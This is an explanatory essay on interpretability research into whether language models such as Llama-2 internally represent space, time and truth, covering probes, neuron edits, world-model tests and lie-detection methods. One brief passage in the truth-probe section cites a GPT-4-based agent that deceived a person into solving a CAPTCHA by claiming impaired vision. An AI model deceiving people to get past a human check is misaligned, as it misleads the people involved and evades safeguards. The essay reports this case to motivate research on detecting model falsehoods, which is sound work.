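Davis pointed out that the paper's figure puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic Ocean. Marcus wrote that no sensible person would think there were cities there, so this was not a map. However, the positions come from a probe fitted to minimise squared error, which can put a city in the ocean even if the model does not represent it there. Newark, which Marcus mentions, could be an example. If the activation leaves it equally likely that the name means Newark in New Jersey (40.7°N, 74.2°W) or Newark-on-Trent in England (53.1°N, 0.8°W), the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, 46.9°N, 37.5°W, in the middle of the Atlantic. The ridge penalty makes such errors worse by pulling all predictions toward the centre of the training data.

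This defence also creates a problem for Gurnee and Tegmark. If the probe may have caused the errors in the figure, it may also have produced some of the accuracy, in which case the figure doesn't simply show what Llama-2 contains.

Davis's strongest point was a proposed experiment, which would ask the model how far a misplaced city is from a correctly placed one and check whether the answer fits the wrong position. He said he would "bet very long odds" that it wouldn't. The probed position for Newark, in the mid-Atlantic, is about 4,000 km from Chicago and 2,700 km from London, while the real city in New Jersey is about 1,100 km from Chicago and 5,600 km from London. Correct answers would suggest that the model had not used the probed position, perhaps because it had memorised the distances. Marcus generalised the point, arguing that a model nobody can use for other purposes is "scarcely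 worthy of the name".

The experiment is inconclusive because the model might store an accurate position that the probe reads badly. In that case, the model could still be using its map when it gives correct distances. Testing this requires changing the stored position and measuring how the answers change. Gurnee and Tegmark had no such result for distances in 2023, and they acknowledged in the first version of their paper that the models had trouble with basic spatial questions.

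### Does longitude close on itself?

In a footnote, Marcus passed on another objection from Davis, that the probe treats longitude as a number running from -180 to 180 and ignores the fact that the two ends meet. Suva in Fiji (178.4°E) and Apia in Samoa (171.8°W) are less than 10 degrees apart, but their labels differ by 350.

The labels, however, came from the researchers. Suppose the model did encode longitude as a perfect circle, so that for a place at longitude $\lambda$ (in radians) the activation contained $\cos\lambda$ along one direction and $\sin\lambda$ along another. A linear probe trained to predict $\lambda$ itself could only form weighted sums of the two. With places evenly distributed around the globe, the best such sum is $2\sin\lambda$, and its score is

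$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(2\sin\lambda)}{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)} = \frac{2}{\pi^2/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

This probe would place both Suva and Apia near Greenwich, because $\sin\lambda$ is close to zero at 180 degrees. A model that stored longitude as a perfect circle would therefore score worse in the published test than one that stored it as a line. But few real places are near 180 degrees, so the published scores can't distinguish the two.

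A different target or error measure can account for the Earth's shape. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes probes trained with a loss based on distance over the Earth's surface, alongside the usual squared error. That loss treats 180°E and 180°W as the same place and reflects the fact that a degree of longitude covers less distance toward the poles.

A model may also not need a round map. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on geometry problems using real city coordinates on a flat plane. The project began with a sphere, but the paper concludes that there is no fundamental reason for a nonlinear network to use one geometry internally rather than another. If so, what matters is whether the network gets distances across the Pacific right, which it could in principle do by converting a flat internal map.

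### Circles of days and months

Language models sometimes arrange a repeating quantity in a closed loop. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include both Gurnee and Tegmark, found such loops using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers grouped similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group accounts for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, another open model, the days and months did too.

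Engels and colleagues then tested use. They gave models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, with 49 combinations of day and interval, and the same for months, with 144. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To find the circle, they fitted a linear probe with a circular target. For day number $\alpha$ it was

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right]$$

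They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and set the rest of it to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models toward the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. In Davis's view, the map of places lacked this kind of evidence.

A circle alone would not have been enough. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as expected from random guessing. Its years also form a circle even though 1900 doesn't follow 1999, so a circle doesn't establish that a model treats a quantity as repeating.

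Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that it does. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the hour shifts a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Moving around the circle in an early layer changed the model's output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states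 arranged in a circle.

The steps leave the circle's role in day arithmetic intact, but they matter for maps. Points in the right arrangement can look like a continuous space when a researcher draws a curve through them, just as well-placed country labels can look like coordinates. As for longitude, Engels and colleagues didn't test it. They list both latitude and longitude, citing Gurnee and Tegmark, among the quantities for which earlier work had found one-dimensional linear representations. They also suggest the pair as a possible example of a "separable" feature, one that splits into two statistically independent parts. On that description, a model would have two independent scales, with no combined feature for position. (Real places don't fit it exactly, since the range of latitudes with land varies with longitude.)

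### The revised abstract

Gurnee and Tegmark dropped the phrase "literal world models" before the paper appeared at ICLR in 2024. In the new abstract, they write that further investigation is needed and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They concede in the introduction that representations of space and time are not "a dynamic causal world model in their own right". In the discussion, they "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations underlie a fuller causal model used for inference and prediction.

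That concedes most of what Marcus and Davis asked for about inference, but other parts of the claim remain. In the abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark still contrast "superficial statistics" with more coherent representations of the real world and argue for the latter. The caption of the main figure still refers to "spatial and temporal world models", and they still say that individual neurons provide very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The published paper therefore claims more than that space and time can be decoded from the model, but it does not go as far as claiming that the model contains a model of how the world works.

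### What the term requires

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the term differently. On the weakest definition, a world model is any internal structure that matches the world's, and a probe that works on unseen places is enough to prove that one exists. But word vectors also pass this test to some degree, and few people would say that a table of word vectors has a model of the Earth.

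A stricter definition requires the system to use the structure in its computation. To prove that it does, researchers must change the stored position and show that the output changes to match. Othello-GPT meets this standard for its board, and Mistral 7B meets it for the days of the week.

Marcus uses a stricter definition, under which a world model is a structured representation that supports reliable inferences on novel questions. In one of his examples, a system has to determine from an invented map whether a traveller between two kingdoms must cross a third. To prove that a system has this kind of world model, researchers have to give it tasks outside its training and check that all its answers fit a single consistent world.

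Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, arranges the possibilities on a scale taken from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The scale runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets), to a simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery can show that, but only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier. Mitchell classes findings from training on place names and the patterns in word vectors as maps. She thinks the ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, and says she knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in language models.

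Her classification is close to the published abstract, since a map is an ingredient of a simulator. But she adds that all of these are tools that need a user. A person can work out a route from a paper map, but a map inside a network is useful only if another part of the network can read it, and in the probing experiments it was the probe that read it.

### The streets implied by a taxi model

A network can give excellent directions, and a probe can recover the current location from its activations, even if the network has no consistent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave the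 origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

In this setting the right answer is exact. Call the combination of current intersection and destination a state $q$. Let $L^W(q)$ be all the continuations that are legal from there, and $L^m(s)$ all those the model allows after a sequence $s$. The model has recovered the street network if

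$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ and every } s \text{ that leads to } q$$

Checking whether each move is legal is a poor test of whether a model has a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where the only illegal move is dropping a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

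They therefore compared longer continuations. Compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. Distinction uses routes to two different states and tests whether the model finds the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model finds, and precision is the share of the continuations it gives that are correct.

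| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe identified the current location in 91% of cases. But when two routes led to the same place, the model usually allowed different continuations after each. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They ruled out occasional errors as the explanation by corrupting correct routes at the same error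 rate, which produced a map much closer to the real one.

To test detours, the experimenters replaced the model's turn with another legal one, with some probability at each step. When that probability was 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. (In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes this as closing 1% of the streets, but the 1% is the chance of a detour at each turn.) The training sequences average about 41 tokens, or about 38 turns, and the chance of completing 38 turns without a detour is 0.99 to the power of 38, or 68%, which is close to the share of routes that were valid. This rough calculation suggests that a single detour usually ruined a route.

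The random-walk model is an important exception. It still completed 74% of routes when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns, so its map, although flawed, was good enough to recover from detours. In Othello, too, a model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Coherence is a matter of degree, and varied training data appears to increase it.

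These experiments used small models trained only on directions, so they don't measure Llama-2's geography. Vafa and colleagues did test the 70B Llama-2 on puzzles about seating three people. It solved 77% of the fully specified puzzles but scored only 0.08 on compression, while GPT-4 solved all of them and scored 0.21. The scores also depend on the threshold for counting a continuation as allowed, here a probability of at least 1% for each token. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences to avoid such a threshold. It too warns that probes can wrongly indicate a sound world model.

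### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. An equation-finding program applied to those predictions produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

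Vafa and colleagues tested Othello models by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuning the models on a few examples and checking how they extended the labels. A model that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The trained transformer scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained copy scored 0.708. The trained transformer was worse than the untrained copy at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, as if they had kept only what they needed of the board for the next prediction.

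This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves as the rules require. A network can use such a representation to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something new. Othello models can therefore have a world model, if the term means structure used in computation, and still fail a test of whether that structure supports new inferences.

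Vafa and colleagues also point out that when several descriptions of the world are readable from the same activations, a probe can't determine which of them the model uses. In Llama-2, country labels and coordinates are both readable in this way. A comparable test would be to fine-tune the model on a new function of location, such as the length of the day in June, using places from some countries, and then check whether its answers for places in the remaining countries vary with latitude or stay the same within each country.

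## Does the model use its coordinates? Interventions on space and time

To find out whether Llama-2 uses the information their probes read, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for related neurons and later changed the values of a few. Other researchers have since edited positions, dates and other numbers in several models, including Llama-2.

### Neurons that line up with the probe

A neuron is one unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from the residual stream using its input weights, multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. If $a_i(x)$ is the number and $o_i$ the vector of output weights, the whole MLP computes

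$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,o_i$$

Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or about 350,000 in total. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights $v$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights $w$, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A neuron whose input weights resemble the latitude probe computes something like latitude, and one whose output weights resemble it writes along the latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations for the entity names in their datasets onto the weights of the best-matching neurons. The results tracked the true locations and dates for every type of entity. One neuron in the 7B model, L19.3610 (number 3,610 in layer 19), had a correlation of 0.77 with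 the release dates of songs, films and books.

Gurnee and Tegmark treat such neurons as a lower bound on what the model represents and the probe as an approximate upper bound. The probe was trained on the correct answers, so some of the geometry may come from the probe rather than the model. The neurons' weights come only from next-token training. But models usually spread a feature over many neurons and use each neuron for several features (superposition), so a single neuron should understate how well the whole model represents location or time.

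These neurons are good evidence that the map is not just an artifact of the probe. They are weaker evidence against the country-label hypothesis, because a neuron that responds strongly to Scandinavia, weakly to Italy and not at all to Kenya also correlates with latitude. The search also used the supervised probe to pick the best matches from hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even a random direction might correlate somewhat with release date, because dates account for a fair amount of the variation in the activations. The highest correlation among 350,000 random directions would be a useful baseline for the 0.77.

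Gurnee and Tegmark cited these neurons as evidence that the model uses its coordinates in the first version of the paper, before they had changed any of the neurons. That version describes causal analysis as the natural next step, and its appendices cover only the datasets and further probing results. Gurnee and Tegmark added the experiments on neurons in a later version.

### Pinning and zeroing single neurons

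Pinning a neuron means fixing its value at a constant $c$ for every input. This changes the MLP's output by $(c - a_i(x))\,o_i$, which pushes the residual stream along the neuron's output weights $o_i$.

Gurnee and Tegmark fixed neuron L19.3610 at a range of values while Llama-2 7B completed sentences about a famous song, a film and a book. Each prompt ended with "was written in 19", so the next token gave the decade. They tracked the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and found that changing this neuron alone could change the top prediction for all three works. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in that layer.

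The result shows that the neuron can affect which decade the model names. But there are only three prompts, and the effect can appear in only one place in each. A neuron that made higher digits more likely after "19" would produce the same result, even if it had nothing to do with time. Pinning the neuron while the model completes a price or a house number would help show whether its effect is specific to years. The comparison neurons, numbers 0 to 8, were chosen arbitrarily. Neurons with equally large output weights would have been a stricter control.

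In the second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles about places and about recent art and entertainment. They listed the ten contexts where the model's loss on the next token rose most. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. With the usual natural logarithm, a rise of 2.107 means this probability fell by a factor of $e^{2.107}$, or about 8.

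| Neuron set to zero | Largest rise in loss | Fall in probability | Correct tokens in the ten worst contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | 2.107 | 8.2 times | Seven climate codes, one month, two digits of temperatures |
| Space, L20.7423 | 1.971 | 7.2 times | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", three others |
| Time, L18.9387 | 2.254 | 9.5 times | Nine from titles of songs or albums, one from a name |
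| Time, L19.3610 | 1.082 | 3.0 times | Seven from titles, two digits of years, one from a name |

The climate codes come from the Köppen system, in which "Aw" stands for tropical savanna and "Am" for tropical monsoon. Climate depends heavily on latitude, so a model with a latitude feature could well use it here. But in six of the seven cases the text already describes the climate as tropical, and the neuron may help translate that description into a code without using the place's position.

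All ten contexts for the other space neuron concern European places or sport, such as Mount Etna being one of the tallest volcanoes in Europe. A neuron for being in Europe would produce that list more directly than one for latitude or longitude, so the effect fits the rival explanation of regional features at least as well as it fits coordinates.

The time neurons are harder to interpret. L19.3610 changed the predicted decade in the pinning experiment, but the correct token is a digit of a year in only two of its ten worst contexts. In most of the others, the correct token is part of an album or song title. Dates could help predict these titles, because artists have several albums and knowing that a single came out in 1992 narrows down which album it is from. The neuron could also just be active in sentences about music releases.

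These lists can't show how much the model relies on the neurons overall. Zeroing almost any neuron will worsen the model's prediction of some token in a large body of text, and the ten worst cases don't show the average effect or how it compares with that of zeroing an ordinary neuron. The experiments also cover only the smallest Llama-2 model, although the most accurate maps came from the largest.

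A more basic limitation is that the edits moved activations along a neuron's output weights, not along the probe's direction. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016. A similarity of 0.2 between a neuron's output weights and the probe's direction would be far above chance, but only 4% of the weights' squared length (0.2²) would lie along that direction. The other 96% could be causing the effect. To test whether the model uses the coordinates found by the probe, researchers have to edit activations along the probe's direction.

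### Moving cities along the probe's gradient

A team at Harvard did this in December 2023, in *More than Correlation*, with two models much smaller than Llama-2. GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts the next token, while DeBERTa-v2 has 1.5 billion and fills in missing words. The researchers fitted probes for latitude and longitude, then changed a city's activation step by step in the direction that most reduced the probe's error. They also ran the steps in reverse to increase it.

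First, they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved activations in an earlier layer toward the city's true coordinates, fell when they moved them away, and did not change when they added random noise. Moving Tokyo's activations toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer.

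The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own prediction after "is located in the country of". Eighty steps toward the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could improve it only slightly.

Another explanation for the difference is that the two edits differed greatly in size. For a linear probe with squared error, step size $\eta$ and current error $e$ on one coordinate, each step toward the truth multiplies $e$ by $1 - 2\eta\|w\|^2$, and each step away multiplies it by $1 + 2\eta\|w\|^2$. If $2\eta\|w\|^2$ is 0.1, eighty steps toward the truth shrink an error of 5 degrees to about 0.001 degrees, while eighty steps away enlarge it to about 10,000 degrees, far outside the range of real coordinates.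 The team also used nonlinear probes, for which the growth would differ. Pushing an activation that far in almost any direction could ruin the prediction of the next word. The next-word experiment had no comparison with random changes of the same size, so the collapse is weak evidence that the model uses coordinates. The small gain is statistically reliable, averaging 0.0019 over 100 repetitions, but it is too small to show that coordinates matter much for the answer.

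Both experiments also measured the effect by which country the model named. In the earlier example with three countries, moving an activation along the latitude probe strengthens the label for the northernmost country most, so the model would shift toward naming that country even if it stored no latitude. Both hypotheses predict the changes in the scores for Argentina and Japan, so the study doesn't help to distinguish coordinates from labels, and it is at most indirect evidence about Llama-2.

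### Birth years and longitudes in Llama-2

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) provide the most direct evidence on Llama-2 in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They edited the 7B and 13B models, along with Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, and asked questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and "What is the longitude of Cambridge?", using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They fitted their regression to the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the directions they found describe those answers rather than the true values.

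They used partial least squares, which chooses directions by how strongly they vary together with the target. If $X$ contains the activations and $y$ the answers, both with their means subtracted, the first direction is

$$u_1 = \frac{X^T y}{\|X^T y\|}$$

The method then removes what this direction accounts for and repeats the procedure. Seven directions were enough to predict birth years in the 13B model with an R² of 0.91. Across the models and properties, the best regressions needed between 2 and 17 directions, compared with 50 to 100 when using principal components.

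Heinzerling and Inui made each edit by adding a multiple of one direction, $x' = x + \alpha u_k$, around the end of the name. They did this in five neighbouring layers, centred at 30% of the model's depth, because later layers sometimes undo a change made in only one. They tried 80 values of $\alpha$ for each of 100 new people or places. Without an edit, the 13B model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Editing along the fifth direction moved its answer from 1880 at one end to 2012 at the other.

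They measure success by the Spearman correlation between $\alpha$ and the number in the answer. The table compares this correlation with the regression's accuracy for the 13B model.

| Property | R² of the regression | Correlation between edit and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation was by far the hardest of these to decode but the easiest to edit. Longitude was the hardest to edit, even though it was fairly easy to decode. So a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how much control its direction gives over the output.

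Because Spearman correlation ignores the size of a change, an edit meant to add 50 years could add 5 or 500 and still get a perfect score. When Heinzerling and Inui edited the population of Zittau, a German town, the answer jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step. It later reached 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. These answers are in the right order, but the model seems to have produced familiar large numbers instead of scaling up the town's population.

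The edits also changed answers about other properties. Heinzerling and Inui tested each direction on properties it was not fitted to, which provides a comparison in place of random directions. The average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others in the 13B model, and 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7B model. Some of the effect on other properties is reasonable, since people born later usually die later (birth-year edits had a correlation of 0.68 with death years). But they think much of it comes from properties sharing directions for general numerical size, especially in the 7B model.

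Longitude edits had a correlation of 0.55, no better than the same model's average of 0.58 for directions fitted to the wrong property, which is a serious problem for the world map. The birth-year correlation was much stronger at 0.84, so the results are again better for time than for space. Testing eastern and western places separately could help distinguish longitude from numerical size. An edit that moves places east should change 100°E to 120°E and 100°W to 80°W, whereas one that makes numbers larger would change them to 120°E and 120°W.

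### Objects in a described room

A model can also learn positions from the prompt, for example by reading that a cup is above a table. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller, later relative of Llama-2. They wrote sentences placing one of 61 household objects above, below, left of, right of, in front of or behind another. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

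Tehenan and colleagues then reduced the six probe directions to three dimensions and added one of the resulting vectors to the model's activation just before it answered a question about where an object was. The model named the intended relation in 446 of 600 trials. It succeeded every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79% of trials for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it takes several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest success rate.

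Another possible reason is that the model may have no single axis for depth that an edit could move along. In a single three-dimensional space, "in front" and "behind" should point in opposite directions. Tehenan and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. In the full activation space, "left" and "right" scored 0.82 to 0.97 depending on the layer, but "in front" and "behind" scored only 0.07 to 0.12. After the reduction to three dimensions, "in front" and "behind" scored 0.88 to 0.995, so the reduction produced most of their apparent opposition.

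Even the perfect scores may mean only that the edit made a word more likely, without moving the object in any internal representation of the scene. The vectors come from sentences that contain the words "above" or "left", and the edit comes just before the model has to produce one of those words. Tehenan and colleagues report no comparison with a control direction. The experiment also has little bearing on Llama-2's map of the world, because the positions are temporary facts from a prompt, unlike the location of Paris.

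### From stored values to inferences

In all of these experiments, the output was a direct report of the edited property or something closely tied to it, such as a year or a country. Davis's bet was about an inference, since the model has to combine two positions to get a distance. Heinzerling and Inui left open a similar question about time, namely whether a model's answer to "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" depends on where the two names lie along the birth-year direction.

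Heinzerling and Inui returned to this question with other co-authors in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025). They used partial least squares to find the directions for numeric properties in questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They then edited activations along these directions and concluded that the comparison depends on them. This is closer to what Davis proposed, because the correct answer depends on both people. A comparison is still much less demanding than a distance, since it has only two possible answers and an edit of almost any size in the right direction can reverse the answer.

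A distance test could use the geometry of the Earth in the way that the Othello experiments used the rules of the game. Suppose a researcher moves the stored position of Paris 10 degrees east, to a point in Bavaria. If the model computes distances from stored positions, its answers should change as follows:

| Distance from Paris to | Real position | Position moved 10° east |
|---|---|---|
| London | 340 km | 930 km |
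| Berlin | 880 km | 410 km |

The edit has to raise one distance and lower the other. If it acted on numerical size, both would rise, and if the model had memorised the distances, neither would change. An edit that replaced the label for France with the label for Germany could still move both answers in the right direction, so the test would also need smaller shifts within one country and random edits of the same length.

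## A direction for truth: datasets, probes and transfer tests

A model can retrieve a latitude from a place name alone, but truth is a property of a whole statement. "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia" and "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" differ only in the last word, and neither country name is true or false by itself. The model has to relate the city to the country before its activations can separate the two sentences by truth.

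Researchers also had a practical reason to look for such activations, since language models sometimes write falsehoods when they apparently have the correct information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision. A probe for truth might detect such statements even when nothing in the text indicates that they are false.

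### Two early truth probes

To predict the next words well, a language model seems to need some record of whether the last statement was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", it should predict that the text will call this a misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it should predict something about the other planets. On this reasoning, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to find that record. Their paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, first appeared in April 2023.

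They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took a table of facts, built true statements from its rows, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, which prevented it from just learning facts about one subject.

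Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, and 83% for Llama-2 7B. Asking OPT whether a statement was true, with five solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54% accuracy. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also predicted its truth poorly, because that probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

Azaria and Mitchell needed labels for their training statements. A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text with the answer "Yes", $x^+$, and one with the answer "No", $x^-$. They then looked for a linear probe whose outputs $p$, squashed to lie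 between 0 and 1, behave like probabilities of truth. The probe minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make that term zero, so the second term penalises pairs whose smaller probability is far from 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

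This formula has no term for truth, and a probe could reach a loss of zero by checking which text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored both options and kept the better one. As a result, CCS can't score below 50%.

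Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at about 83%. This suggested that the activations contain information about truth that the model's answers don't always reflect. CCS scored only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model in the study that, like Llama-2, consists of a single network predicting each token from those before it.

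### Failure on the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B, from the generation before Llama-2. The supervised classifier again did well on new topics. They then added "not" to some statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy at three late layers. The last column is for classifiers whose training data included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

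| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that ignored "not" and judged the rest of the sentence as accurately as before would score about 0.18. The scores in the third column lie between these two values. The classifiers had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements, such as a close association between the words, and that mostly remains when "not" is added.

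CCS scored only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for those with it, so it had mainly learned to detect the negation. Subtracting each group's average should have hidden the negation, but the probes in the reported runs had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can tell two groups apart by the shape of their distributions even when their averages are the same. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several variants and report similar results. Even when the subtraction works, it removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

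More varied training data might fix these failures, but it would not answer a conceptual objection that Levinstein and Herrmann also raised. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence. These are mostly statements that are also commonly believed, found in textbooks and easy to check online. A probe that tracked any of these properties would score as well as one that tracked truth. Researchers often can't label the statements that could distinguish between these probes.

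CCS needs no labels, but it has the same problem. On any question where most people hold an opinion, they believe either the statement or its negation, so "commonly believed" meets the consistency requirement as well as "true" does. Levinstein and Herrmann state the point more generally. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" would pass too. This goes slightly too far, because the second term is not the one CCS uses. CCS applies the same test to the negated sentence. If $x$ is true but few people believe it, then neither $x$ nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, and the two outputs add up to 0 instead of 1. "Commonly believed" by itself has no such gap.

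They also distinguish what a probe outputs from what a model believes. In their example, someone forecasts share prices by always reversing the advice of an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his views, and he doesn't act on them. Following a 2023 paper by Harding, they require that a pattern of activations both carry information the model uses and be able to misrepresent the relevant property. High probe accuracy can count as evidence that this last condition isn't met, because a probe for belief should give the wrong answer wherever the model is mistaken, and training on true labels penalises it for doing so.

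Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue against Bender and her co-authors that tracking the truth may help a system predict text, and that whether a given model does so is an empirical question. Better detectors developed since then have not settled it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them on models trained to hold hidden beliefs and found that none could support confident claims about what a model believes.

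### Statements with uncontroversial answers

Marks and Tegmark responded mainly through their choice of data. They limited "truth" to the truth or falsehood of factual statements, leaving out deception, answers to questions and anything open to debate. They then wrote datasets of statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for the models to understand.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
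|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Zagreb is in Japan. (false) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Zagreb is not in Japan. (true) | 1,496 |
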